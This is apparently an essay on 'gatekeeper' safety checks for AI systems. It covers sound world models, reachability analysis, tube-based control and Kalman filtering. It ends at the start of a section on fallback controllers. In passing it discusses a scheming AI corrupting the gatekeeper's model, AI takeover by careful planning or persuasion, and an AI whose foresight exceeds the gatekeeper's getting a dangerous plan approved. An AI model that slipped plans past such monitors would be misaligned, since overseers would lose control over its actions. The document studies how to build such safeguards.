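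Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to bounds as much as to forecasts. Lorenz's sphere follows from his equations, but that doesn't show that the equations describe a real layer of fluid. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells, which people have to infer from data with cautious allowances for what they don't know. Dickson complains that the hardest part of the job gets only a footnote. One of Ammann's examples has a similar gap. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This was good enough to beat most human players, but she notes that nobody has certified how large the approximation's error can be. She would rely on run-time monitoring to catch any deviation.

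Dickson is less fair when he says that advocates mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of zero, since Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept a bound on the probability of harm. Dickson answers that a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is not an interesting guarantee, and that proving even a weak bound would take nearly as much modelling as proving a strong one. The first point seems right for pathogens, but a 1% chance per year of a power line overheating might be better than what operators have now.

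### The argument from dangerous plans

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans with high reliability, which it could do only if it could predict the results of its actions. If AI systems can become that dangerous, they argue, it must also be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who believes both that the world is too chaotic to model and that an AI could take it over by careful planning. But it shows only that an accurate model could exist. The gatekeeper needs such a model, and the AI's predictions may be encoded in billions of numerical weights that nobody knows how to read.

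The defenders' precautions widen this gap. Ammann does not want AI to write the gatekeeper's model unsupervised, because a scheming AI could corrupt it. Human experts would write it with help from narrower AI systems, and ideally people could audit all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both interpretable and highly accurate, so they suggest that the gatekeeper should allow for a set of things a person might do. The AI, which doesn't have to be interpretable, may be able to predict which of them the person will do.

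Suppose the AI has learned that a particular control-room operator always silences one of the alarms. If the gatekeeper's model allows for that response, the gatekeeper can block a plan that would be dangerous with the alarm silenced, though it will probably block some harmless plans too. If the people who wrote the model never thought of that response, the gatekeeper may approve the dangerous plan, whose outcome only the AI can foresee.

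An AI can also carry out a long plan without predicting far ahead, just as a driver can cross a continent by reacting to traffic rather than forecasting it. Success at a long task is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the route in advance. A gatekeeper can also correct its estimates along the way, but it has to judge an irreversible action before the action happens. The planner's job is easier too, because it can choose the most predictable route and ignore side effects that don't matter to its goal but that the gatekeeper has to consider. The reply also doesn't cover accidents, which can happen without any human or AI predicting them.

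### Every method has assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that doubts about world models apply to every approach to safety. Testing and training rest on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Ammann adds that gatekeepers may not need more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other methods do.

That is a fair defence against being singled out, but it does not make a guarantee last any longer. Dalrymple and colleagues go too far when they suggest that if nobody can model the world accurately enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it at all. Methods differ in how much of the world their users have to be right about, and for how long. For example, a circuit breaker that cuts the current at a fixed level can keep a power line from overheating whatever the households on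 it do. The engineer has to trust the breaker and a little physics, but doesn't need a year of accurate demand forecasts.

### The domains that remain

The two sides are closer on chaos than the argument implies. In the original thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple excluded applications that are chaotic, hard to measure or without a solid scientific consensus, and asked for problems whose difficulty comes from "a lot of moving parts". Ammann likewise writes that the approach best suits domains that are scientifically well understood and "not dominated by chaotic dynamics", such as electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development.

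She accepts that this leaves out chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. It also leaves out problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out. These exclusions cover much of what worried Dickson, including misinformation and any takeover that works by persuading people. Ammann answers that verified software, power grids and water supplies would limit the damage that a rogue person or AI could do. That may be true, but defending against a dangerous AI falls well short of guaranteeing what it will do.

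ARIA's early list of possible applications was less strict than its criteria. Besides weather prediction, the list included robots working around people, long-term planning of research portfolios, infectious disease, and climate. Ammann's newer thesis leaves infectious disease and climate out of its plans for certified autonomy.

Whether a domain is suitable also depends on the time span and the variable. Chaos hardly affects a power grid over the next hour, but it greatly affects the supply of wind power over the next month. Even then, it can't raise a wind farm's output above the capacity of its turbines, so a specification that is safe at any output between zero and that capacity needs no weather forecast.

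Averaging over people also has limits. If the electricity demand of each of 10,000 households typically varies by half its usual level, independently of the others, their total demand varies by only about 0.5%. But the variations stop cancelling out when all the households respond to the same thing, such as a change in the price of electricity, which an AI that runs the grid may set.

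## The case for models that bound the truth instead of predicting it

An over-approximation gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction, and it is wrong only if the true outcome falls outside the set. If the set includes every level that household demand might reach after a price change, for example, the gatekeeper doesn't have to know which one will occur. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains this with two terms from formal methods. The model has to be *sound*, which means that everything it implies is true, but it doesn't have to be *complete*, which would mean that it implies everything that is true.

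### Probabilities and possibilities

A probabilistic model gives each outcome a probability, while a *nondeterministic* model gives a set of possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. A nondeterministic model suits what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has good grounds for choosing any particular probability. A model can also combine the two. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sets of possible human behaviors, some of which may themselves involve chance.

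Using a model that predicts behavior instead of one that bounds it can change whether a system passes verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for tools that verify systems with neural-network controllers. In one task, a collision-avoidance system advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. For several of the advisories, the model allows three different accelerations, and the aircraft must avoid a near-collision whichever one the pilot picks. Tools that can't handle every combination may test only the middle acceleration or only the worst. From one of the four starting climb rates, two tools proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, as a model of the typical pilot would assume, but found a near-collision if the pilot always picks the worst.

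### Sound abstraction

Every world model leaves out detail. Dalrymple and colleagues call a simplified model a *sound abstraction* if it never rules out anything the real system could do. Whenever the real system moves one step from any state, the result, described in the model's terms, must be among the next states the model allows.

Suppose a model describes a power line only as cool (below 60 °C), warm (60 to 80 °C) or hot (80 °C and above), and the real temperature can change by up to 5 degrees per step. A sound model has to let a warm line become cool, stay warm or become hot, and let a cool line stay cool or become warm. A model in which a warm line always stays warm is unsound, because a line at 78 °C can reach 83 °C.

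In this sound model, a cool line can become hot in two steps, but the real line would need at least five. The label "warm" doesn't record where in the range the temperature is, so the model has to allow for the top of the range at every step. The model's set of possible outcomes always includes all the real ones, but it grows faster than the real set.

### Following a set through time

To look several steps ahead with such a model, the gatekeeper runs a rollout of sets, starting with one that contains the current state, such as every battery charge between 40 and 42 megawatt-hours. It then computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after the first action, and uses that set as the starting point for the next step. Engineers call the states the system could be in at a given time its *reachable set*. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026)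 explains, computing this set exactly is generally intractable when the system is nonlinear and has a neural-network controller, so tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain it.

If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states and the model is sound, the plan is safe. If one does overlap, the overlap may contain only states that the real system can't reach. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore calls this result inconclusive, but a gatekeeper would still have to block the plan.

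### The wrapping effect

The simplest shape for a reachable set is a box, which has a separate range for each variable. Suppose there are two variables, the true set starts as an upright square, and each step of the dynamics turns it by 45 degrees without changing its size. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides √2 times as long. The next step turns this box by 45 degrees, so the tool has to draw a larger box around it. The boxes therefore have a growth factor of √2, or about 1.41, although the real system's is 1. After ten steps, the sides are (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as long as at the start. This is called the *wrapping effect*.

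*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives the general formula: a turn by an angle θ multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Many small turns can therefore widen the box more than a few large ones. A full revolution makes the box 16 times as wide if done in eight turns of 45 degrees, but about 480 times as wide if done in 360 turns of one degree. In practice, most tools in the competition failed on a task in which the controller balances a pole on a cart and acts 50 times a second. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that such frequent control steps make the computed sets too large.

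Boxes can grow without limit even when the real system is stable. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives the example of a signal filter that computes each new value as 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus an input. In an ordinary simulation, the output settles near 14. Revol replaced the starting value and the input with narrow ranges. The range for the output was 0.1 wide at the first step, 117 at the tenth and more than 10¹⁷⁰ at the 500th.

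The difference comes from the minus sign. In the real filter, the two terms partly cancel because consecutive values are related. Interval arithmetic treats their ranges as unrelated, so subtracting one from the other gives a wider range. An engineer who saw only the ranges would conclude that the output of a stable filter might grow without limit.

### Better shapes and smaller pieces

One remedy is to use a shape that can turn with the set. A *zonotope* is a box that a linear transformation has stretched, slanted or flattened. Tools store it as a centre and a list of directions, called generators. A rotated zonotope is still a zonotope, so the turning square causes no wrapping.

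However, each step also adds new uncertainty. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) shows that the sum of two zonotopes keeps the generators of both. If each five-minute step adds two generators, the list has more than 210,000 after a year. A standard way to shorten the list, described in *RAZeR* (2026), is to replace some of the generators with a box, but this makes the set larger again.

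Another remedy, Lohner's method, keeps the boxes but rotates the coordinate system along with the set. When *Covers for Initial Value Problem* applied a method of this type to a rotating square, 85 small boxes were enough to cover it throughout a full revolution, whereas the number of boxes kept rising without the rotating coordinates. Revol also lists a simpler trick for linear systems, computing the state several steps ahead in one jump so that related terms can cancel before the tool draws a box.

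Curved sets are harder to bound tightly. In another example from *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, the dynamics bend a straight line into a parabola. Any convex shape, such as a zonotope, that contains the ends of the parabola must also contain the straight line between them, so it includes many states the system can't reach. Small boxes can follow the curve, but the method used 213 of them at a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 at a tolerance of 0.02.

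Splitting also takes more computation as the number of variables rises. Cutting each variable's range in half gives 4 pieces for two variables and 4,096 for twelve. In the 2026 competition, a tool called CROWN-Reach split the starting set of a simulated quadrotor into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour to verify five seconds of flight. CORA, which uses a type of zonotope that can bend, took 33 seconds.

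### How far verification reaches today

In that competition, four tools tried 12 tasks. Most tasks lasted 10 to 50 control steps, and for a battery that acts every five minutes, 50 steps is about four hours. No controller had more than a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one tool had become much faster.

Networks studied on their own are much larger than those studied in control loops. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists benchmark networks with up to 68 million parameters. A control loop is harder to verify because the network's output changes the state, which becomes its next input, so any looseness in the computed set of possible states carries into the next step.

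No tool solved a task in which one spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds while staying below a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time". Another tool, JuliaReach, could prove safety only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, since the spacecraft and its controller are fairly simple.

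Akinwande and colleagues get further on some tasks by treating the whole loop as one calculation, which preserves relationships between steps that boxes discard. They tested their tool, CLIPPER, on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, adapted to discrete time steps. The specifications hold in eight of these, and CLIPPER certified six of the eight, more than any of the five tools they compared it with. It could not certify the spacecraft or the quadrotor.

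### Feedback that keeps the set small

Better shapes track uncertainty more tightly, but feedback can reduce the uncertainty itself. In *tube-based control*, the controller uses the model to plan a path as if there were no disturbances. At each step it measures the gap between the real state and the planned one, and adds a correction that pulls the real state back towards the plan. *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) gives the equation for the gap, e. With a single variable, it is

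e(t+1) = (a + bk)·e(t) + w(t).

Here a is the factor by which the system multiplies a gap at each step without feedback (k = 0), b is the effect of the control, and k is the strength of the correction. The term w(t) is the new disturbance at each step, which has to include the model's own error. With feedback, the engineer can choose k so that the growth factor, a + bk, lies between −1 and 1. If w never exceeds ε in size, the gap then never exceeds ε/(1 − |a + bk|), however many steps the system takes.

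For example, a battery might receive up to 0.1 megawatt-hours more or less than planned at every step. Its charge has a growth factor of 1, so these differences can add up. If the controller corrects half the gap between actual and planned charge at each step, the factor falls to 0.5. The table compares the bounds for these two cases and an unstable system.

| Steps | Battery without feedback | Unstable system (a = 1.1) without feedback | Either system with the factor cut to 0.5 |
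|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 13,780 | 0.2 |
| 105,120 (one year) | 10,512 | about 10⁴³⁵¹ | 0.2 |

The *tube* is the set of possible gaps between the real state and the planned one, placed around each state in the plan. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, prove that in a linear system with bounded disturbances, the real state stays inside the tube at every step of the plan. The set of gaps is *invariant*, meaning that once the gap is inside the set, the feedback keeps it there.

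The plan has to leave room for the tube. In Raković and Mayne's example, an object moves along a line, its position must not exceed 1.85, and disturbances can change its position and speed by up to 0.5 at each step. The tube extends 0.925 on either side of the planned position, so the plan must stay below 0.925. The corrections can also use more than a third of the available force, so the plan must use only what remains. If the disturbances were three times as large, this feedback would need more force than the controller has, and there would be no acceptable plan.

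Nonlinear systems need a different proof that gaps shrink. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, together with a proof that nearby trajectories converge exponentially while they stay inside a certain region. Training took less than ten minutes. The proof doesn't show that the quadrotor will stay inside the region, so an engineer would have to show that separately.

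### Where the error bound comes from

All these guarantees assume a known bound on the disturbance w. A single disturbance larger than that bound can push the state out of the tube.

The most reliable bounds come from physical limits. A battery whose electronics can deliver at most two megawatts can't send more than about 0.17 megawatt-hours to the grid in five minutes, whatever its software does. Such a bound holds even in untested conditions, but it is usually much wider than the errors in practice.

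Engineers can get tighter bounds from data. A *Markov decision process* is a model that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. An *interval* Markov decision process gives a range for each probability, and the verifier assumes the worst combination of values within the ranges. Suppose a battery has made the same discharge 1,000 times while the line was warm, and the line has never become hot. If the trials were independent, the chance of the line becoming hot on each discharge could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the battery repeated this discharge every five minutes for a day, the worst case would be a 58% chance of the line becoming hot at some point that day. More data would narrow the range, but only if the probabilities stay the same and the model's states capture everything that affects them.

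*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. An engineer might measure the model's error in 999 test cases kept out of its training, and rank the errors by size. There is then at least a 99% chance that the error in the next case will be no larger than the 990th smallest, because the new error is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, though the bound will then be wide.

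The method assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change how likely the data are. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable, but consecutive steps in a single run usually aren't, because a large error at one step makes a large error at the next more likely. Engineers can instead treat each run as one case and bound its largest error, but a 99% bound on a year-long run would then require at least 99 earlier years of data. The assumption also fails if the AI starts to act differently or changes how people behave.

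Even when the assumption holds, the 99% is an average over all cases. If one day in a hundred falls in a heatwave, the bound could fail on every one of those days and still hold 99% of the time.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, addresses this problem of changing conditions. Researchers can already train world models with a measurable *abstraction error*, a bound on how far the simplified model's behavior differs from the real system's. But Delgrange notes that current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data keep coming from the same source or that the agent has already explored every state. In one example, a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe, but the training data contain none of the forklifts that use it.

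Delgrange proposes updating the error estimate as the robot collects data, treating the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough evidence, and using the estimate to limit how far ahead the robot plans. This research agenda has not yet been tested as a whole. It builds partly on an existing method, *safe policy improvement*, which keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new way of acting only if it is an improvement under all of them. So far the method needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to large problems.

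### When the set is too large to be useful

The main objection is that a set of outcomes wide enough to contain the truth may grow until the gatekeeper has to block every useful action. In the earlier example, the total demand of the 10,000 households typically varies by only about 0.5% as long as they act independently. A nondeterministic model that allows each household to use up to 50% more or less than usual, and assumes nothing about how the households are related, has to allow the total to vary by 50% as well. A battery that kept enough in reserve for this would have little left to trade. But relying on the 0.5% figure is safe only until something, such as a price change, makes all the households respond at once.

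Defenders can reply that much of the growth is avoidable. Some of it comes from the shape of the computed sets, and some from controllers that weren't designed to be verified. The 2026 competition included two versions of a controller for a robot that has to drive around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the version trained in the usual way, on individual states, and 2.3 seconds to verify the version trained on whole sets of states. Developers could similarly train an AI to propose actions whose consequences are easy to bound.

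This reply is convincing for systems that a controller can steer back to a plan. A battery's charge can stay within 0.2 megawatt-hours of its schedule all year if the disturbances stay within their bound and the sensors are accurate. But no controller can steer the weather back to a forecast, so the set of possible weather states keeps growing until new measurements rule some of them out.

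## The case for correcting the model with measurements between actions

A gatekeeper that measures the world between actions can correct its estimate of the state after each action and start the next rollout from there, so it doesn't have to predict a whole year from one starting state. Engineers call this correction *state estimation*, and meteorologists call it *data assimilation*. It can keep errors small even when the system is unstable and the model is inexact, as long as the measurements reveal every error that would not fade on its own.

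### Weighing a prediction against a measurement

Suppose the model predicts that a power line is at 80 °C, and a sensor reads 84 °C. If their errors have the same variance (average squared size), the best estimate is halfway between, at 82 °C. If the sensor's errors have three times the variance of the model's, the sensor gets a quarter of the weight, and the best estimate is 81 °C.

*A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) turned this weighting into a procedure that repeats at every step, now known as the *Kalman filter*. For a single variable x, the system and the sensor are

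x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t).

Here a is the growth factor, u is the effect of the action, and y is the sensor reading. The random disturbance w has variance Q, and the measurement error v has variance R. Engineers often include the model's one-step error in w.

Let P be the variance of the prediction's error. The filter moves the prediction part of the way towards the reading:

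corrected estimate = prediction + K·(reading − prediction).

The fraction K is the *gain*. The error that remains is 1 − K times the prediction's error plus K times the sensor's. If the two are independent, its variance is

C = (1 − K)²P + K²R.

Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives the best gain, K = P/(P + R), and with this gain C = PR/(P + R), which is smaller than both P and R. Over the next step the dynamics multiply the error by a, and a new disturbance arrives, so

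next P = a²C + Q.

The action u drops out because its value is known. With many variables, matrices replace these numbers, but the cycle is the same.

### An unstable example

In this example, the growth factor is 1.1, the disturbance variance Q is 0.01, the measurement variance R is 0.04, and the initial prediction is poor, with a variance of 1.

| Step | Predicted variance | Gain | Corrected variance | Variance without measurements |
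|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.038 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.59 | 0.023 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.49 | 0.020 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.44 | 0.018 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 0.031 | 0.44 | 0.018 | 11,931 |

The filter relies almost entirely on the first reading, then settles into a steady balance between prediction and reading. Setting the next P equal to P gives P² − 0.0184P − 0.0004 = 0, whose positive solution is 0.0312. The typical error is then about 0.18 before each reading and 0.13 after it, which is lower than the sensor's own typical error of 0.2. Without measurements, the typical error at step 50 is about 109.

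In each cycle, the correction removes 44% of the error and the dynamics multiply the rest by 1.1, so the net growth factor is 0.62. After ten cycles, less than 1% of the starting error is left. The feedback in tube-based control also brings the growth factor below 1, but it does so by changing how the real system behaves. The Kalman filter changes only the estimate, so the controller still has to stabilize the system.

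None of the variances in the table depend on the sensor's readings. An engineer can therefore calculate the filter's accuracy before switching it on, but only if a, Q and R are right. If they are wrong, the filter will still report a variance of 0.018, however large the real error is.

### What the measurements have to reveal

A system with several variables has several *modes*, patterns of change that each grow or shrink by a fixed factor per step. The system is *detectable* if every mode that doesn't die out on its own shows up in the measurements. *Large-time behavior and accuracy of the Mean-Field Ensemble Kalman Filter* (Hoffmann, Park and Stuart, 2026) gives the formal condition. If the matrix A moves the state forward one step and the matrix H turns the state into sensor readings, there must be some matrix K for which repeatedly multiplying any error by A − KH shrinks it toward zero.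 In the example above, A is 1.1 and H is 1, so any K between 0.1 and 2.1 works. With no sensor, H is 0, so A − KH is 1.1 whatever K is, and the error grows.

A battery's charge is not detectable from current measurements alone, because an error in the controller's running total of charge never fades and never affects a current reading. If the controller also measures voltage, which depends on charge, it can correct the total. It can also find a constant bias in the current sensor, because the bias keeps pushing the total away from the charge indicated by the voltage, always in the same direction. But if the voltage sensor has an unknown offset, the controller cannot separate that offset from the charge, however many readings it takes.

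In *On asymptotic stability of the time-varying Kalman filter for unstabilizable linear systems*, Rawlings, Quah and Müller (2026) proved that the effect of a wrong starting estimate dies out if and only if the system is detectable and the filter doesn't start with zero uncertainty about a quantity that neither fades nor receives random disturbances. A constant sensor bias is one such quantity. If an engineer sets the initial bias estimate to zero with no uncertainty, the filter's gain for the bias stays at zero and no data can change the estimate.

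Even in a detectable system, the error may settle at too high a level. With a perfect model and a growth factor a above 1, the predicted variance settles at (a² − 1)R, where R is the sensor's variance. This is about 0.2R for a = 1.1 and 8R for a = 3.

### Large nonlinear systems

A Kalman filter keeps a covariance for every pair of variables, so a model with a million variables needs a table of a trillion numbers. Its formulas also assume linear dynamics. Researchers have three main ways around these problems.

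*Four-dimensional variational assimilation* (4D-Var) looks for the starting state whose trajectory best fits everything known over a window of time. With one variable, it minimises

(x(0) − prior estimate)²/B + the sum over the window of (y(t) − x(t))²/R,

where B is the variance of the prior estimate and the model computes each x(t) from x(0). For linear systems, Rawlings and his co-authors use a version that also allows for disturbances at each step, and its solution is the same as the Kalman filter's. The basic version of 4D-Var treats the model as perfect within the window. It also needs an *adjoint*, a program that works backwards from each mismatch to the change in the starting state that would reduce it. In a chaotic system, a long window gives many starting states that fit better than their neighbours, and the search can stop at the wrong one.

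Ensemble Kalman filters run perhaps a hundred copies of the model from slightly different states and use the spread of the copies to estimate the covariances. With so few copies, unrelated variables can appear correlated by chance, so a reading in one city may wrongly change the estimate for another. A common remedy, localisation, ignores correlations between distant places. *Time-Uniform Accuracy of Ensemble Kalman Filters With Localization* (2026) points out that this reduces sampling error but adds a bias, because some distant correlations are real.

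*Particle filters* also run many copies of the model, but they weight each one by how well it matches the readings. With enough copies, this gives the right probabilities even for nonlinear systems. However, the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of independent measurements. If a copy has an even chance of being close to each of 100 independent readings, only about one in 10³⁰ will be close to all of them. In practice, nearly all the weight ends up on a single copy.

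Ensemble Kalman filters can give good estimates for nonlinear systems, although they don't give the right probabilities even with infinitely many copies. *Long-Time Accuracy of Ensemble Kalman Filters for Chaotic and Machine-Learned Dynamical Systems* (Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek, 2024) proves that the estimates can be good if the system stays within limits and has a "squeezing" property, a nonlinear form of detectability. This property requires that, for any two possible states, the difference between them in the unmeasured variables after one step is smaller than the whole difference was before.

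Lorenz's 1963 equations meet this condition if a sensor measures only one of the three variables often enough. A filter can therefore track the system indefinitely, even though nobody can forecast its exact state far ahead.

The theorem also covers learned models. In the long run, the average error is at most a constant times the sum of the measurement noise and the model's one-step error in the unmeasured variables. The model only has to be accurate one step at a time, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of steps. But the bound applies only to the average, so it doesn't rule out an occasional large error.

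### When the filter ignores its measurements

Suppose a battery loses 0.01 megawatt-hours per step through a leak missing from the model. A voltage sensor gives the charge with a variance of 0.04, and the engineer sets the process noise variance, Q, to zero because the model seems exact. The Kalman filter then gives every reading equal weight, so the gain at step t is 1/t. After 1,000 steps, or about three and a half days, the filter calculates a typical error of 0.006 megawatt-hours, but the real error is 5 megawatt-hours, and each new reading corrects only a thousandth of it.

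*Adaptive covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter by Gaussian scale mixtures* (2018) defines *filter divergence* as an actual error far larger than the filter's covariance implies. Small ensembles are prone to it even when the model is good, because they tend to underestimate their error. Sparse measurements also make it more likely. *Nonlinear stability and ergodicity of ensemble based Kalman filters* (2015) describes ensembles that behave well when sensors cover the whole state, but when sensors cover only part of it, the ensembles' values can grow too large for the computer to represent.

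The usual fix is *inflation*, which means increasing the filter's estimate of its own error. *Ensemble-filtered vortex modeling of strongly disturbed aerodynamic flows* (2020) distinguishes two kinds. Multiplicative inflation spreads the copies further from their average, mainly to make up for having too few of them. Additive inflation adds random noise, mainly to make up for errors in the model. In the battery example, raising Q from 0 to 0.01 keeps the gain at about 0.39, and the error from the leak settles at 0.016 megawatt-hours instead of growing to 5.

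Too much inflation makes the estimate follow the sensor's noise. *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (2015) therefore tested a version that adds extra inflation only when the filter shows signs of trouble. This version prevented the runaway values without making the filter less accurate, and it rarely added the extra inflation in weakly turbulent conditions.

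Engineers can also check the *residuals*, the differences between readings and predictions. If the filter's assumptions are right, the residuals have variance P + R. In the leaking battery with Q at zero, they would typically be three times the expected size after about 120 steps, or ten hours. A gatekeeper could hand control to a fallback when the residuals are too large. But this check can reveal only errors that affect a reading, so it offers no protection against hidden variables.

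### Estimating the model as well as the state

Inflation keeps the estimated charge close to the truth, but it doesn't repair the model. Every one-hour rollout still leaves out the leak and ends 0.12 megawatt-hours too high, on top of the error in the starting estimate. It is better to treat the leak as an extra state variable that is assumed constant. When readings are repeatedly lower than predicted, the filter raises its estimate of the leak, and later rollouts use the new estimate.

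The conditions for estimating a state also apply to parameters. An error in a constant parameter has a growth factor of exactly 1, so measurements can correct it only if the parameter affects them. For example, measurements taken while a battery is idle can't show how much its discharge heats a power line. A gatekeeper that allows only gentle discharges will also collect little evidence about strong ones.

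The filter must also keep adjusting its estimate. Rawlings and his co-authors give an example in which the filter's gain for estimating a constant shrinks over time, and even a disturbance that dies away makes the error grow without limit. Engineers usually avoid this by assuming that each parameter drifts a little at every step.

Parameters that multiply the state are harder to estimate. If the growth factor a is unknown, a·x is a product of two unknowns, so the estimation problem becomes nonlinear even though the system is linear. *Auto-differentiable data assimilation* (2026) presents a general framework for learning the dynamics and the filter's settings together, directly from noisy and sparse observations.

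Each update also changes the model that people have audited. An engineer could limit the updates to a few named parameters and verify the controller in advance for every value within set ranges. If an estimate left its range, the gatekeeper could stop relying on the model. If the updates instead changed thousands of weights in a neural network, the engineer would have no such ranges to check.

### Correcting learned world models

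Researchers have recently applied the same ideas to learned models of robots. An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, leave the learned model unchanged and use its past errors to correct its next prediction. They keep a running estimate of where the robot should be and compare it with each new observation. The gap between them follows

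gap(t+1) = (1 − g)·gap(t) + new model error,

where g is the strength of the correction, between 0 and 1. This is the compounding recursion with a growth factor below 1, so the gap can't exceed the largest model error divided by g.

An and colleagues tested the method with robot arms that started in unfamiliar positions. The method reduced the mean squared prediction error by 65% when a real robot placed a peach in a box and by 76% when it opened a drawer. Together with a second technique that concentrates on what the robot can control, it raised the success rate from 40% to 80% with the peach and from 20% to 70% with the drawer, in 20 trials each. A Kalman filter also improved the predictions in three simulated tasks, but the method's errors were 8 to 22% smaller than the filter's.

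If the model's error settles to a constant, the correction eventually removes all of it from the next prediction. But the researchers measured the error and found that it kept changing throughout each task. A correction based on past errors helps when errors persist. If the error changed sign at every step, the correction could make a prediction up to twice as wrong.

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) updates the model itself. After executing each group of actions, the system takes one small training step on recent observations, changing only the last layers of the network, and then plans again. In a task where the system pushes a block to a target, this nearly doubled the success rate for shapes absent from the model's training data. The gains were modest when the researchers coloured the block or its target red, probably because the model used colour to distinguish the block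 from the target.

A fixed model can also become less accurate because the agent that uses it changes. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares a fixed model with one that kept learning in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment where an agent carries out science tasks through text commands. As training changed the agent's behavior, the share of observations that the fixed model predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68%. The updated model stayed at 84 to 86%, although the two were tested on different situations because each had its own agent. Even the updated model failed to predict about a quarter of the steps that ended an episode, and after those steps there was no next action to correct.

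Weather researchers are also training models to do the assimilation step. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), most AI weather models still start from a state prepared by an assimilation system, but GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather forecast directly from observations. *FlowDA* (2026) replaces the assimilation step with a neural network, because learned forecasts are now so fast that conventional assimilation is the slow part. The drawback for a gatekeeper is that a learned correction may have no explicit gain or variance for an engineer to check. The engineer would need to test its reported uncertainty against real errors, especially in unusual conditions.

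### What this gives a gatekeeper

If measurements fix the state to within a distance r before every check, the error at the end of a look-ahead of h steps is at most

Lʰ·r + ε(Lʰ − 1)/(L − 1).

The bound doesn't depend on the sequence length n, so it is the same for the last check of the year as for the first. With L = 1.1, ε = 0.1 and r = 0.2, it is 0.32 for a one-step check and 2.8 for a twelve-step check.

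By the formula, even a perfect sensor would lower the twelve-step bound only from 2.8 to 2.1, because most of the error enters during the rollout. To lower it further, the gatekeeper needs a better model or a shorter look-ahead. It could also measure more often when predictions look doubtful. *FlexiWorld* (2026) suggests doing so whenever several learned models disagree, but leaves testing the idea to future work.

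The bound stays the same all year only if r, ε and L do. If households buy electric cars and the demand model becomes less accurate, ε rises, and the gatekeeper has to detect this and either update the model or allow for a larger error. Most filters report a variance, which describes the typical size of errors but doesn't set an upper limit. If the errors are normally distributed, about 7 of the year's 105,120 checks will start from an estimate that is off by more than four standard deviations.

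### Harm that a correction can't undo

A measurement corrects the estimate only after the action. If a discharge overheats a power line until it sags into a tree, the next reading will record the temperature accurately, but only after the damage is done. Correcting the model this way therefore suits actions whose errors stay small and reversible until the next reading. For an irreversible action, the gatekeeper has to rely on its prediction.

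Late measurements lengthen that prediction, because if readings arrive d steps late, the gatekeeper has to predict d steps to estimate the present and then h more to check the next action. When measurements are infrequent, errors grow between them. In the unstable example, the typical error just before a reading is 0.18 with a reading at every step, 0.72 with one every ten steps, and 35 with one every fifty.

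Actions can also distort the measurements. A battery's voltage drops while it is discharging, so a filter that infers charge directly from voltage will underestimate the charge when the battery is under heavy load. An engineer who knows about this effect can add it to the model. Other actions remove measurements. If the AI cuts power to a district to protect a line, it may also switch off the sensors there, and the state estimate for that district will get worse until they come back on.

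## The case for short verified horizons with a safe fallback

When an action could do irreversible harm, a gatekeeper can't rely on the next measurement to correct a mistake, but it may not need a long forecast either. Before each action, it can check that a fallback controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. A *recoverable state* is one from which the fallback can do this. If the system starts in a recoverable state and every approved action leads to another, the fallback can still bring it to safety after any number of actions.

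### A car that can always stop

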